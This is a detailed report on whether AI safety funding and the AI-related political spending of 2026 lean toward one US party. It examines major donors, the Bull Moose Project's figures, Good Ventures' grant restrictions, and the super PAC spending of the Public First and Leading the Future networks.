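The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names Jaan Tallinn beside Moskovitz as one of the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Tallinn is Estonian, and US law bars foreign nationals from donating to American candidates, parties or super PACs unless they are permanent residents, so election records are a poor guide to his politics. Salon (2024) reports that he invested $25 million in the AI company Anthropic and led its first large funding round, of $124 million. Salon's writer found this hard to reconcile with Tallinn's warnings about a race to build advanced AI. That is a fair complaint about his consistency, but it doesn't concern the Democrats.

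Vitalik Buterin is a Canadian citizen born in Russia, and the same law applies to him. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million on paper. That gift may exceed everything Moskovitz and Tuna had given to AI safety by then, and it made the institute one of the richest organisations in the field without help from Good Ventures. The institute has since become one of the movement's most visible campaigners. The Inquirer reports that in about a year the institute funded 30 projects to produce online content about AI safety, under a programme meant to spend $100,000 a month.

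Elon Musk fits the accusation even less well. In January 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for what became the first large programme of AI safety grants. He donated to both parties at the time, but by 2024 he was giving $291.5 million to support Republicans, nearly six times what Moskovitz gave to support Democrats. Peter Thiel, another early donor, also went on to back Trump and has since become a harsh critic of the AI safety movement.

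Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Buterin show that people did not need to be Democrats to pay for AI safety, but they are weaker evidence about the present. Musk's and Thiel's best-known gifts are about a decade old or more, and came before the subject had a party label. Tallinn and Buterin stand outside American party politics. None of the four seems to give large sums to both the Republican Party and AI safety today, and a critic who says that the movement lacks a Republican counterpart to Dustin Moskovitz is right.

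### What share does Good Ventures pay?

Nobody publishes an audited total for AI safety funding. The most specific estimate is in Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a largely machine-written reference page. It attributes $63.6 million in 2024 to Moskovitz and Tuna, or about 60 percent of the field's external funding, which implies a total of roughly $106 million. Longterm Wiki also cites a progress report in which Coefficient Giving put its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety research at about $50 million. That would be 47 percent of the same total, but it excludes policy grants, so the real share should be higher. The estimate of half to 60 percent is based on these two figures, and better records could change it.

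"External" funding appears to leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ many of the field's researchers, and including those researchers' salaries would reduce the couple's share, perhaps by a lot. But external grants are the better measure for the political accusation, because they pay for the nonprofits and advocates whom David Sacks and others have attacked.

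The couple's share also depends on the period measured. A large gift made in 2021, such as Buterin's, barely shows up in figures for a single later year's grants. The couple could therefore have given well under half of all the money donated over a decade, even if the field's annual budget depends heavily on them.

An organisation that gets half its income from one funder has a reason to avoid offending that funder, whichever party the funder supports. This lends some support to the argument that Good Ventures' preferences shaped which conservative groups received grants. But a funder's political donations are poor evidence of what its grants pay for. Moskovitz and Tuna also pay for malaria nets, and their politics don't affect how well the nets work.

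### The Bull Moose Project's $611 million

The biggest numbers in the debate come from *The $43 Billion Machine*, published in late April 2026 by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. It describes a network of "Effective Altruist megadonors" and people connected with Anthropic who, it says, have deployed $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. It puts their political giving at more than $611 million, 99.8 percent of it to Democrats, and attributes $135 million of that to Moskovitz.

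The $135 million figure for Moskovitz is close to what other sources show. The Capital Research Center's $74 million up to 2022 and OpenSecrets' $50.7 million for 2024 add up to about $125 million. Including Tuna's gifts from 2016 brings the couple's total to almost $133 million. The claim that Moskovitz gave nothing to Republicans also fits everything else on record. But $135 million is only 22 percent of the $611 million total, and the rest is much harder to connect with AI safety.

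| Donors | Political giving | Share of $611 million |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz | $135 million | 22% |
| Bankman-Fried and his FTX colleagues | At most about $89 million | 15% |
| Reed Hastings | At least $20 million | 3% |
| Everyone else, including Reid Hoffman and Anthropic's other investors, directors and staff | About $367 million | 60% |

The FTX row favors the Bull Moose Project's case because it uses the Institute for New Economic Thinking's total, which includes gifts to Republicans. Even so, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, the two named donors who have certainly funded AI safety on a large scale, account for at most about 37 percent of the money.

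Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, gave more than $20 million to Democrats before he joined Anthropic's board in May 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, so those donations cannot have been part of his work for the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists Hoffman among the main backers of Future Forward, the super PAC that Moskovitz also supports. Hoffman has defended Anthropic, but he is better known as an enthusiast for AI than as someone who warns against it. The Bull Moose Project calls both men part of the "funder class", but its executive summary identifies no grant from either to an AI safety organisation. Sitting on an AI company's board or publicly praising the company does not make someone a funder of the AI safety movement.

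In an earlier count, from 2025, the Examiner reached $174 million by adding together gifts from Anthropic's chief executive, directors and investors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave about $214,000, or roughly 0.12 percent of the total. Most of the money came from people who were already major Democratic donors and who also had a stake in the company or a seat on its board. By the same method, one could call almost any successful technology company a Democratic operation, or a Republican one if its investors included a major Republican donor such as Elon Musk.

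### Three versions of 99.8 percent

The 99.8 percent figure has been applied to different groups. In the executive summary, it covers the whole $611 million. In the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, the group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, applies it only to political donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, so the inconsistency is the group's own. Lydia Moynihan gave a third version in the New York Post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. She wrote that the $611 million went to candidates, "dark money groups" and others, and that 99.8 percent of the candidates were Democrats.

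All three versions could be roughly true, but it would be quite a coincidence if each figure were exactly 99.8 percent. The version about Anthropic's staff is easy to believe. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that the two politicians who received the most money from the company's employees in the 2026 campaign were Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, both Democrats.

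The version of the claim that covers the whole $611 million implies that only about $1.2 million went to Republicans. But people at FTX gave Republicans at least $23.9 million in the 2022 cycle alone, so the Bull Moose Project must have counted Bankman-Fried and left out Salame. Leaving out Salame is defensible because he had no evident role in AI safety, but the same test would exclude Hastings and probably Hoffman. Adding the FTX money for Republicans would lower the Democratic share only to about 96 percent. The network's donors would still be overwhelmingly Democratic, but the method is too imprecise to justify a percentage with a decimal point.

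### Charitable grants as "support for Democrats"

Buzzetti's press release says that these groups have spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". By the Bull Moose Project's own figures, about a tenth of that was political giving. Grants from Coefficient Giving account for $3.9 billion, almost two-thirds of the $5.9 billion total, and were mostly for nonpartisan causes such as global health.

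AI safety is a small part of Coefficient Giving's work. Longterm Wiki puts the couple's AI safety grants at about $336 million out of more than $4 billion and gives the share as 12 percent, but those figures work out to about 8 percent. Since $336 million is exactly 12 percent of $2.8 billion, the page probably combines an older AI safety figure with a newer total. If so, the AI safety figure is too low, and the true share is likely around a tenth.

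Those causes include vaccine research, farm animals, housing and charities that GiveWell recommends, which distribute mosquito nets, treat children for parasitic worms and give cash to very poor families. Mosquito nets are not a distinctively left-wing cause, since evangelical churches pay for them too. Housing is a mixed case, because the groups that Good Ventures funds are active mainly in Democratic cities but want to remove regulations, as many conservatives do.

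Some of the money did go to groups on the left. Coefficient Giving has had a separate advocacy arm, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, and LittleSis' *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists Tides Advocacy, Citizen Action of New York and Real Justice PAC among its recipients. Real Justice works to elect prosecutors who oppose cash bail, and Tuna has personally given it more than $2.25 million. A conservative who objects to the couple's influence on criminal justice has good evidence. But these grants have nothing to do with testing AI models, so they are better evidence about the politics of Good Ventures than about AI safety.

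The Bull Moose Project names the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute as "front groups", alongside the Tides Foundation and Arabella Advisors, which handle money for many progressive causes. But much of the institute's money came from Buterin, and Musk funded its first grants programme, which doesn't fit the description of a front for Democratic donors. The Bull Moose Project also complains that the network is copying California's Senate Bill 53 in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. Republicans run all five states, and such a law could not pass there without their votes.

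In its report, the Bull Moose Project demands "sunlight" on anonymous money, but it is itself a 501(c)(4) organisation and need not name its donors. Its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026) thanks "supporters" for a rapid expansion without naming them. The group doesn't seem to speak simply for the technology industry. It has campaigned against Google and asked candidates to refuse donations from big technology companies. In the second quarter of 2026, it also promoted an article by its own Anthony Constantini titled "Bad Actors Could Trick AI Into Deleting the Internet. Policymakers Should Act". Still, readers cannot check whether any of its funders would gain from weaker AI rules.

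### The $37.8 billion that nobody has spent

Most of the "$43 billion machine" is not yet spendable money. The $37.8 billion in commitments, about 86 percent of the total, appears to depend largely on pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The value of those pledges will rise and fall with the company's share price. The founders could spend the money on AI safety, cancer research or Democratic campaigns, and nobody can tell from the pledges alone which they will choose. The Bull Moose Project's assumption that the money will be "politically aligned" is a forecast, though the founders' ties to effective altruism make it reasonable to expect that some will go to AI safety.

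If 5 percent of this money went to AI safety, that would be almost $1.9 billion, about 18 times the estimated total of outside funding for 2024. The pool may be even larger. Pirate Wires (2026) estimated in August that stock market listings by the leading AI companies could release well over $100 billion in equity pledged to philanthropy. With donations on this scale, AI safety would depend much less on Moskovitz and Tuna and much more on people who made their fortunes at the companies that safety advocates want to regulate. Critics might then have a stronger complaint about conflicts of interest than they now have about Democratic donors.

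## Did funders refuse to pay for conservative work on AI safety?

In 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, wrote in a forum comment that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work that was even slightly right of center. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving the next year. After another user pointed to its support for a right-of-center think tank in Norway, Habryka explained that he meant US politics. Dustin Moskovitz's donations to Democrats show his politics, but Habryka alleged that those politics determined which AI safety groups got money. Habryka wants more work on AI safety, so he can't be dismissed as an industry lobbyist.

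Habryka blamed Moskovitz and not the grantmaker's staff, many of whom he thought would gladly have funded groups on the right. He said Moskovitz was very active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with anything that looked right-wing. Habryka expected this to polarize the whole subject, because policy groups would avoid working with conservatives for fear of losing all their funding.

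Habryka also said he had pieced the claim together from things he had heard. He was confident of the broad trend, but warned that he was speculating about people who had reasons to hide their motives, and that he was more likely than usual to have details wrong. He also had a grievance, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding every Lightcone programme except LessWrong.

### What Open Philanthropy conceded

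Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy, responded in November 2024 in the forum thread *lukeprog's Quick takes*. His first post did not mention Habryka. He wrote that almost all the US work his organisation funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan and engaged policymakers in both parties. But he acknowledged that most people in AI governance and policy, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them, were left of center and had mostly left-of-center contacts. He therefore considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent, and said his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects to several funders.

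A user called Jason noticed that Muehlhauser had not listed Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, among those funders. Five days later Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He described the boundaries as fuzzy and said they were far from the aversion Habryka had alleged. Another user asked which kinds he meant but got no answer in the thread.

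This concession is better evidence than the original accusation, because Muehlhauser knew the policy first-hand and had good reason to play it down. He made it only when asked directly. Habryka complained, with some justification, that most readers of the first post would have concluded that Good Ventures was not particularly reluctant to fund the right.

Muehlhauser did not confirm Habryka's explanation of the policy, and others proposed different ones. Some thought Good Ventures was avoiding racist views held by some people around the rationalist community, the circle associated with LessWrong, and had no objection to conservatism as such. That might explain why it stopped funding certain rationalist projects, but not a reluctance to fund right-of-center AI policy. In April 2025 Habryka repeated his case on a podcast, *Bandwidth rules everything around me*, and said that Moskovitz had become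 more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. A commenter there called this an oversimplification, arguing that Moskovitz also felt morally responsible for what his money did and lacked the time to scrutinize every grant. All these motives could have operated together, but only a wish to protect his standing among Democrats would make the policy partisan in the sense critics of AI safety mean.

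### Could conservatives get the money elsewhere?

Muehlhauser argued that the policy made little practical difference. He said his team had searched for right-of-center projects for years and had found only a few good enough to recommend. He added that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for this work, but that promising proposals were lacking.

Habryka disagreed. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and guessed that most projects it turned down never found another funder. Muehlhauser rejected the 95 percent figure, particularly for his own team. He had acknowledged in his first post that the other funders declined most of his organisation's recommendations, but said the intended recipients often got funding anyway.

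Later figures suggest that Habryka's estimate was too high on a simple count. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50 percent, and that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled to over $200 million. This implies that those donors supplied very roughly 15 percent of the total in 2024 ($100 million of $670 million) and about 20 percent in 2025. The gap is partly because Habryka left out money that he thought donors would have given without Open Philanthropy's advice. These totals cover every cause from malaria to farm animals, so they don't show how much was available for conservatives working on AI.

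The restriction affected only part of the AI budget. Muehlhauser said that most of the money went to training people and to basic research, and Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety research grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Experiments on how to control a language model are not obviously partisan. But legislators meet the policy groups, so a partisan imbalance among those groups harms the movement's reputation out of proportion to their share of the money.

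### What the grants show

Open Philanthropy funded at least one right-of-center group to work on AI safety. It gave the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, $552,500 in June 2023 for policy research and advocacy, according to its *Foundation for American Innovation AI safety policy advocacy*. Good Ventures lists the same grant, so the money was probably Moskovitz and Tuna's. Open Philanthropy later gave the think tank another $423,500 for operational support, according to *Foundation for American Innovation exit grant*. Foundations use "exit grant" to mean a last payment to a group they are about to stop funding.

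Open Philanthropy paid a conservative think tank almost $1 million, so it can't have had a fixed rule against funding anything right of center. But its exit fits the later version of Habryka's claim, in which the change began around the middle of 2023. The exit fits an ordinary judgement about the quality of the work equally well, and Open Philanthropy gave no reason for leaving.

Its older grants in other fields are also evidence against a long-standing ban on conservative work. In 2021 it supported the criminal justice centre of the American Conservative Union, which organises the CPAC conference. It also made three immigration grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots. If Good Ventures was generally reluctant to fund conservative work, that reluctance was fairly new.

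One participant in the forum debate tried to test the claim by giving o1-preview, an OpenAI model, a list of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and asking it to find right-of-center political organisations in the United States. It found none. When asked for left-of-center ones, it included groups working on housing, global health and animal welfare, some of which belong to neither side. The result therefore depended heavily on which groups the model classified as political. A list of successful applicants also can't show whether conservatives were turned away or never applied.

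Good Ventures has since relaxed its position. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now open to a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not expect this to make a huge difference, because it was already working with more donors. The announcement makes it harder to argue that the earlier restriction was trivial. By then, Republicans had controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress for more than eight months, so any funder interested in federal AI policy had a practical reason to want conservative grantees.

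There appears to be no public record of a grant from Good Ventures to a right-of-center AI policy group since that announcement. That is weak evidence that none exists, because Coefficient Giving does not publish every grant. Its recent hires don't show a clear preference for the left or the right. Zachary Atran, who joined in March 2026 as an adviser on US AI policy, had worked for Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, according to his Coefficient Giving profile. In July it put Caleb Watney in charge of its work on US AI policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney had worked at two free-market think tanks, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center, and at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats.

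The clearest recent example of a grant to a conservative group came from another funder, the Future of Life Institute. In July 2026 its announcement *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) reported a $550,000 grant to the institute of that name, which studies marriage and child well-being, for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project. The grant shows that a conservative organisation was willing to take AI safety money by 2026, but not that similar proposals existed in 2024, when Muehlhauser said he could find so few, or that this one would have met his team's standard.

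Funding conservative work also draws accusations. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article, alleges that effective altruists built a fake grassroots group, Humans First, to "infiltrate the right", and recruited Joe Allen, an associate of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, as a co-founder. A critic can consistently object both to a funder that shuns conservatives and to one that supports them secretly. But a critic who treats any refusal to fund conservatives as proof of bias, and any grant to them as proof of infiltration, could not count any pattern of grants in a funder's favour.

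### How far left are effective altruists?

The 70 percent left-leaning figure that Forlini cites comes from a 2024 survey with 2,078 respondents. Each chose one political label, and the main options were left, center left, center, center right, right and libertarian. "Left-leaning" combines left and center left. Another 11.9 percent chose center, 7.3 percent chose libertarian, and 4.5 percent were right-leaning. One reader objected that a single scale hides much of the variety in the community's political views.

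Two years earlier the imbalance was larger. *EA Survey 2022*, with 3,567 respondents, found 76.6 percent on the left and 2.9 percent on the right. The ratio of left to right fell from about 26:1 in 2022 to about 16:1 in 2024. Much of the movement within the left was towards the center. Of the 228 people who called themselves "left" in 2022 and whom the researchers could track to 2024, 61 had switched to "center left".

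Youth explains only a little of the imbalance. Among American respondents to an earlier survey, people on the left outnumbered people on the right by about 37 to 1, while in Generation Z, Democrats outnumber Republicans by only about 2 to 1. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because one ratio measures ideology and the other measures party identification, and about half of Generation Z identify with neither party.

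Many respondents to surveys of effective altruists live outside the United States, and nobody knows how well the samples represent the movement. Muehlhauser's remark that most people in AI policy are left of center is more direct evidence about that field than any of these surveys, though he gave no percentage.

### How a cautious funder could push a field leftward

Good Ventures' caution could have made AI policy more left-wing even if nobody there wanted that. Suppose policy groups must renew their funding every two years, and the main funder accepts nearly every recommendation from its advisers, as Habryka says Good Ventures once did. Equally good conservative groups have to look elsewhere and succeed 60 percent of the time, a rate Habryka said would not surprise him. After three renewals, only 0.6³, or about 22 percent, of the conservative groups would still be open, compared with nearly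 all of the others. If Muehlhauser is right that his team could consistently find money for such work, the true rate is much closer to 100 percent and the effect almost disappears.

Uncertainty could do as much harm as refusals, because people who don't know where a funder's limits lie will keep well away from them. According to *Bandwidth rules everything around me*, Habryka thought that a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. In a 2024 discussion of other areas that Good Ventures was leaving, a commenter who was evidently Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had produced a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce.

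Recruitment could then make the imbalance last. People tend to hire through their own contacts, so an office full of Democrats attracts few Republican applicants, and few Republicans learn enough about AI safety to start their own groups. Years later, a grantmaker looks for good conservative proposals and truthfully reports that there are hardly any. Habryka made a version of this argument to Muehlhauser, saying that his team rarely met people who could do such work, partly because of choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

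Good Ventures' caution may have helped preserve the political imbalance in AI policy, but it is unlikely to have created it. Effective altruists already leaned strongly left in 2019, about four years before the change that Habryka describes. A movement that recruited heavily at elite universities would probably have leaned left under any funder.

Coefficient Giving could settle much of the argument by releasing its application records with the names removed. The records would need to show how staff scored each project before considering who might pay for it, which donors they approached, whether the project got money and how long that took. If right-of-center projects got money less often than others with the same score, or waited much longer for it, Habryka would be largely right. If they did equally well, Muehlhauser's explanation would be stronger.

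Even those records would miss projects that people never proposed because they expected a refusal. If fear of Good Ventures had been holding conservatives back, their applications to Coefficient Giving should have risen after the October 2025 change was announced. Republican control of Washington would also have encouraged more of them to apply, so researchers would need to compare any increase with the trend at a funder that never had the restriction. A similar rise at both would suggest that the election was responsible.

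## Which party did AI money support in the 2026 elections?

Election donations usually show a party preference more clearly than charitable grants, because federal filings list the candidate each payment helped or attacked. In 2026, the candidates Anthropic's employees donated to were overwhelmingly Democrats. The main pro-safety network spent more than half its money on one Democrat in New York and most of the rest on Republicans, while Anthropic's PAC split its gifts almost evenly between the parties. The industry's campaign against strict regulation also backed both parties but leaned Republican.

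### What employees gave to candidates

Transformer, a publication about AI and politics whose main donor is Coefficient Giving, analysed federal filings up to the end of March 2026. It found 302 hard-money donations from Anthropic employees, totalling more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, totalling more than $300,000. Anthropic employees gave the most to Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember running for Congress, who received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate in San Francisco, who received more than $110,000. Both had written state AI safety bills. Half of the Anthropic donors gave $6,500 or more in total, and the largest donor gave over $146,000 across several campaigns. Anyone can check these sums against public records, so Transformer's funding matters less here than it would for an opinion.

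Later filings, up to October, raise the totals for both men. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page in its campaign finance tracker, lists seven candidates who received money from the company's staff:

| Candidate | Office sought | From Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | House, New York | $263,000 |
| Scott Wiener | House, California | $202,199 |
| Manny Rutinel | House, Colorado | $191,863 |
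| Mallory McMorrow | Senate, Michigan | $63,000 |
| Abdul El-Sayed | Senate, Michigan | $28,600 |
| Valerie Foushee | House, North Carolina | $17,500 |
| Colin Allred | House, Texas | $14,000 |

All seven are Democrats, and together they received about $780,000. That is less than the $880,000 Transformer had already counted in the spring, so the tracker must leave out some recipients, a few of whom could be Republicans. But it does list gifts to Republicans from employees of other companies, including $18,500 from Google staff, mostly executives, to Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The main pro-safety network also supported Ricketts, which made him an obvious choice for any Anthropic employee who wanted to back a Republican, but the tracker shows no gifts to him from Anthropic employees.

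Workers at other AI companies also preferred Democrats, as Anthropic's staff did. About 93 percent of the Google money in the same tracker went to Democrats. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that 17 OpenAI employees had given $93,000 to Wiener and 16 had given $86,000 to Bores by June, even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to pay for the campaign against Bores. Sam Altman gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who had introduced an AI security bill.

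Some employees gave far more to super PACs. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic researcher, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores. An OpenAI employee gave $200,000 to the same super PAC.

### Public First and the limits on Anthropic's money

Public First is a network made up of an advocacy group and three super PACs tied to it. The advocacy group, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) headed by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. One of the super PACs, also called Public First, can support either party. Jobs and Democracy PAC works with Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC, led by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart of Utah, works with Republicans.

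Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Axios (2026) reports that the group can use the money only for policy work, not to influence the election of any particular candidate. Legal caution may explain part of this restriction, because federal contractors can't pay for elections and government agencies were still using Anthropic's products when it made the first gift.

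The restriction keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign advertisements, but the gift can still affect elections. If one donor covers a group's research and lobbying, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Nobody outside the group knows who most of those donors are. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic, and called this ironic for a group whose top policy issue was "Accountability and Transparency".

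The amount Public First Action passed to the three super PACs later grew to about $24.3 million, roughly four-fifths of everything they raised, according to the contributions listed in Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, part of a database run by the writer Molly White. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic, but if Public First Action has kept to the company's terms, all of the $24.3 million came from other, unnamed donors. The public record doesn't show whether they are the Democratic donors whom critics blame.

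The named donors mostly work in AI. Dario Amodei gave the Public First super PAC $1 million, and five of his employees gave it another $2.15 million. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that he wanted to counter the AI industry's spending. Mission Local reports that a Google DeepMind engineer gave $250,000.

These donors gave to the super PAC that can support either party, but by the end of September it had transferred $4.05 million to its Democratic affiliate and $300,000 to its Republican one. Anthropic's staff gave most of their money in May and June, shortly before Bores's primary, so the imbalance may reflect the urgency of that race more than a general preference for Democrats. Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, also gave $100,000 directly to each of the two affiliates.

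### Which candidates Public First backed

By 1 December Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $18.49 million on candidates, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Of this, $15.03 million supported Bores and $1.62 million supported Foushee, the congresswoman from North Carolina. Another $1.23 million supported three other Democrats, Brian Poindexter, Colin Allred and Bob Brooks. The PAC also spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado.

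Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows that the Republican affiliate had spent $7.88 million. The affiliate supported eight Republicans, including Carlos De La Cruz in Texas ($1.49 million), Celeste Maloy in Utah ($1 million), Rhett Marques in Alabama ($960,000) and Kevin Hern, who ran for the Senate in Oklahoma ($808,000). It spent another $838,000 against two other Republicans. Most of that was spent against Daniel Franzese, who was running for the same Florida House seat as Scott Singer, whom the affiliate supported.

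The network's party balance depends heavily on whether Bores's race is counted. With it, 68 percent of the network's spending supported Democrats and 27 percent supported Republicans. Without it, 25 percent supported Democrats and 62 percent supported Republicans.

### AnthroPAC

Anthropic set up a PAC in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund it voluntarily, with a limit of $5,000 each per year, and that the PAC planned to give to both parties. The gifts listed in Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) total $104,000 for 43 Republicans and $94,250 for 38 Democrats. The largest sum, $7,500, went to James Risch, a Republican senator. Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Republican congressman Jay Obernolte each received $3,500. The PAC also gave $15,000 to each party's House and Senate campaign committees.

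Most of the recipients already sat in Congress, and neither Bores nor Wiener was among them. Many large companies give this way because they expect to need access to whoever holds office. The even split therefore shows a company maintaining good relations with both parties, but it is weak evidence of what the employees who funded the donations believe.

### Leading the Future and Greg Brockman

Leading the Future, the largest political network opposing strict AI regulation, has the same structure as Public First. Its lead super PAC sends money to Think Big, which works with Democrats, and to American Mission, which works with Republicans. The network wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $80.8 million in contributions, including $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and a combined $25 million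 from Brockman and his wife Anna. The network claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference might be pledges or money held by Build American AI, its affiliated 501(c)(4) group.

Leading the Future gave a fuller list of the donors to its super PACs than Public First did. It spent $37.6 million, of which 50 percent supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats and 22 percent opposed Bores. It spent nothing against Republicans. The Democrats it supported included Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle in New York and Melissa Bean in Illinois. WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future also funded a PAC for Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, where state politicians were fighting over AI regulation.

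Trump's allies found the network too friendly to Democrats. One of its two leaders used to be Schumer's press secretary. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that Trump's allies saw a new group, Innovation Council, as the remedy. The network is hard to describe as a Republican front, because it supports Democrats and annoys the White House.

Brockman's other large gift went to MAGA Inc., an openly partisan super PAC that supports Trump. Mission Local reports that he and his wife gave a combined $50 million to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future. Subtracting their gifts to Leading the Future leaves about $25 million for MAGA Inc., nearly as much as the Public First network spent on candidates.

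The table leaves out gifts to party committees by other people in the industry, which also favoured Republicans. In Citation Needed's list of the largest recipients, committees and super PACs working for the Republican Party or its members of Congress got about $13.3 million, and their Democratic equivalents got about $3.6 million.

| Source of money | Total | Supporting Democrats | Supporting Republicans | Opposing candidates |
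|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety side** | | | | |
| Anthropic staff, to tracked candidates | $780,000 | 100% | 0% | None |
| Public First network | $26.4 million | 68% | 27% | 5%, all against Republicans |
| Public First without the Bores race | $11.3 million | 25% | 62% | 13%, all against Republicans |
| AnthroPAC, to candidates | $198,250 | 48% | 52% | None |
| **Opponents of strict regulation** | | | | |
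| Leading the Future network | $37.6 million | 28% | 50% | 22%, all against Bores |
| Leading the Future without the Bores race | $29.4 million | 36% | 64% | None |
| Brockmans, to MAGA Inc. | About $25 million | 0% | 100% | Not applicable |

Outside the Bores race, each network spent a little over 60 percent of its money supporting Republicans. Both wanted influence over a Republican-controlled Congress. The two sides differ greatly only when personal donations are included, because Anthropic's staff gave to Democrats and the Brockmans gave to Republicans. The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. alone was about 30 times what Anthropic's staff gave to the tracked Democratic candidates.

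### How the candidates did

The two networks competed mainly in primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in their primary spending, including $21.3 million for and against Bores. A week before the November election, only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten a candidate who wrote an AI safety law, but Lasher wasn't an obvious ally, because he had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

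| Race | Main spending by the two networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12, Democratic primary | Public First: $15 million for Bores. Leading the Future: $8.2 million against him | Bores lost |
| North Carolina 4, Democratic primary | Public First: $1.6 million for Foushee | Foushee won |
| Illinois 2, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Jackson lost |
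| Illinois 8, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $1.1 million for Bean | Bean won |
| Colorado 8 | Public First: $600,000 against Evans (Republican) | Evans lost to Rutinel |
| Alabama 2 | Public First: $960,000 for Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won in November |
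| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| New York 15 | Leading the Future: $1.1 million for Torres (Democrat) | Torres won |

The primary results for Foushee, Jackson and Bean come from Transformer, and most of the November results come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Victories in safe seats are weak evidence of a network's strength. Torres, for example, held a district that White's *Election results* lists as solidly Democratic. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) criticises cryptocurrency PACs for improving their win rates by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on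 the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Public First overstated the November results when it called them a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Its own candidate in Alabama also lost, and Democrats were winning across the country. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped shape key races, but voters angry about a data center may have no opinion on testing frontier models.

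### Was the safety side's money partisan?

Support for Democrats who want AI regulation could be motivated by AI policy or by party loyalty. A donor who cares only about AI would give to Bores because of his bill, and a loyal Democrat who works in AI could also give to him. The useful evidence comes from races where these two donors would support different candidates.

The $15 million spent on Bores in the New York primary, like Sam Bankman-Fried's money in the 2022 primaries, could affect only which Democrat won, because the seat was almost certain to stay Democratic. More than half of Public First's spending therefore looks driven by the issue of AI regulation, or by a wish to punish Leading the Future for attacking a supporter of regulation.

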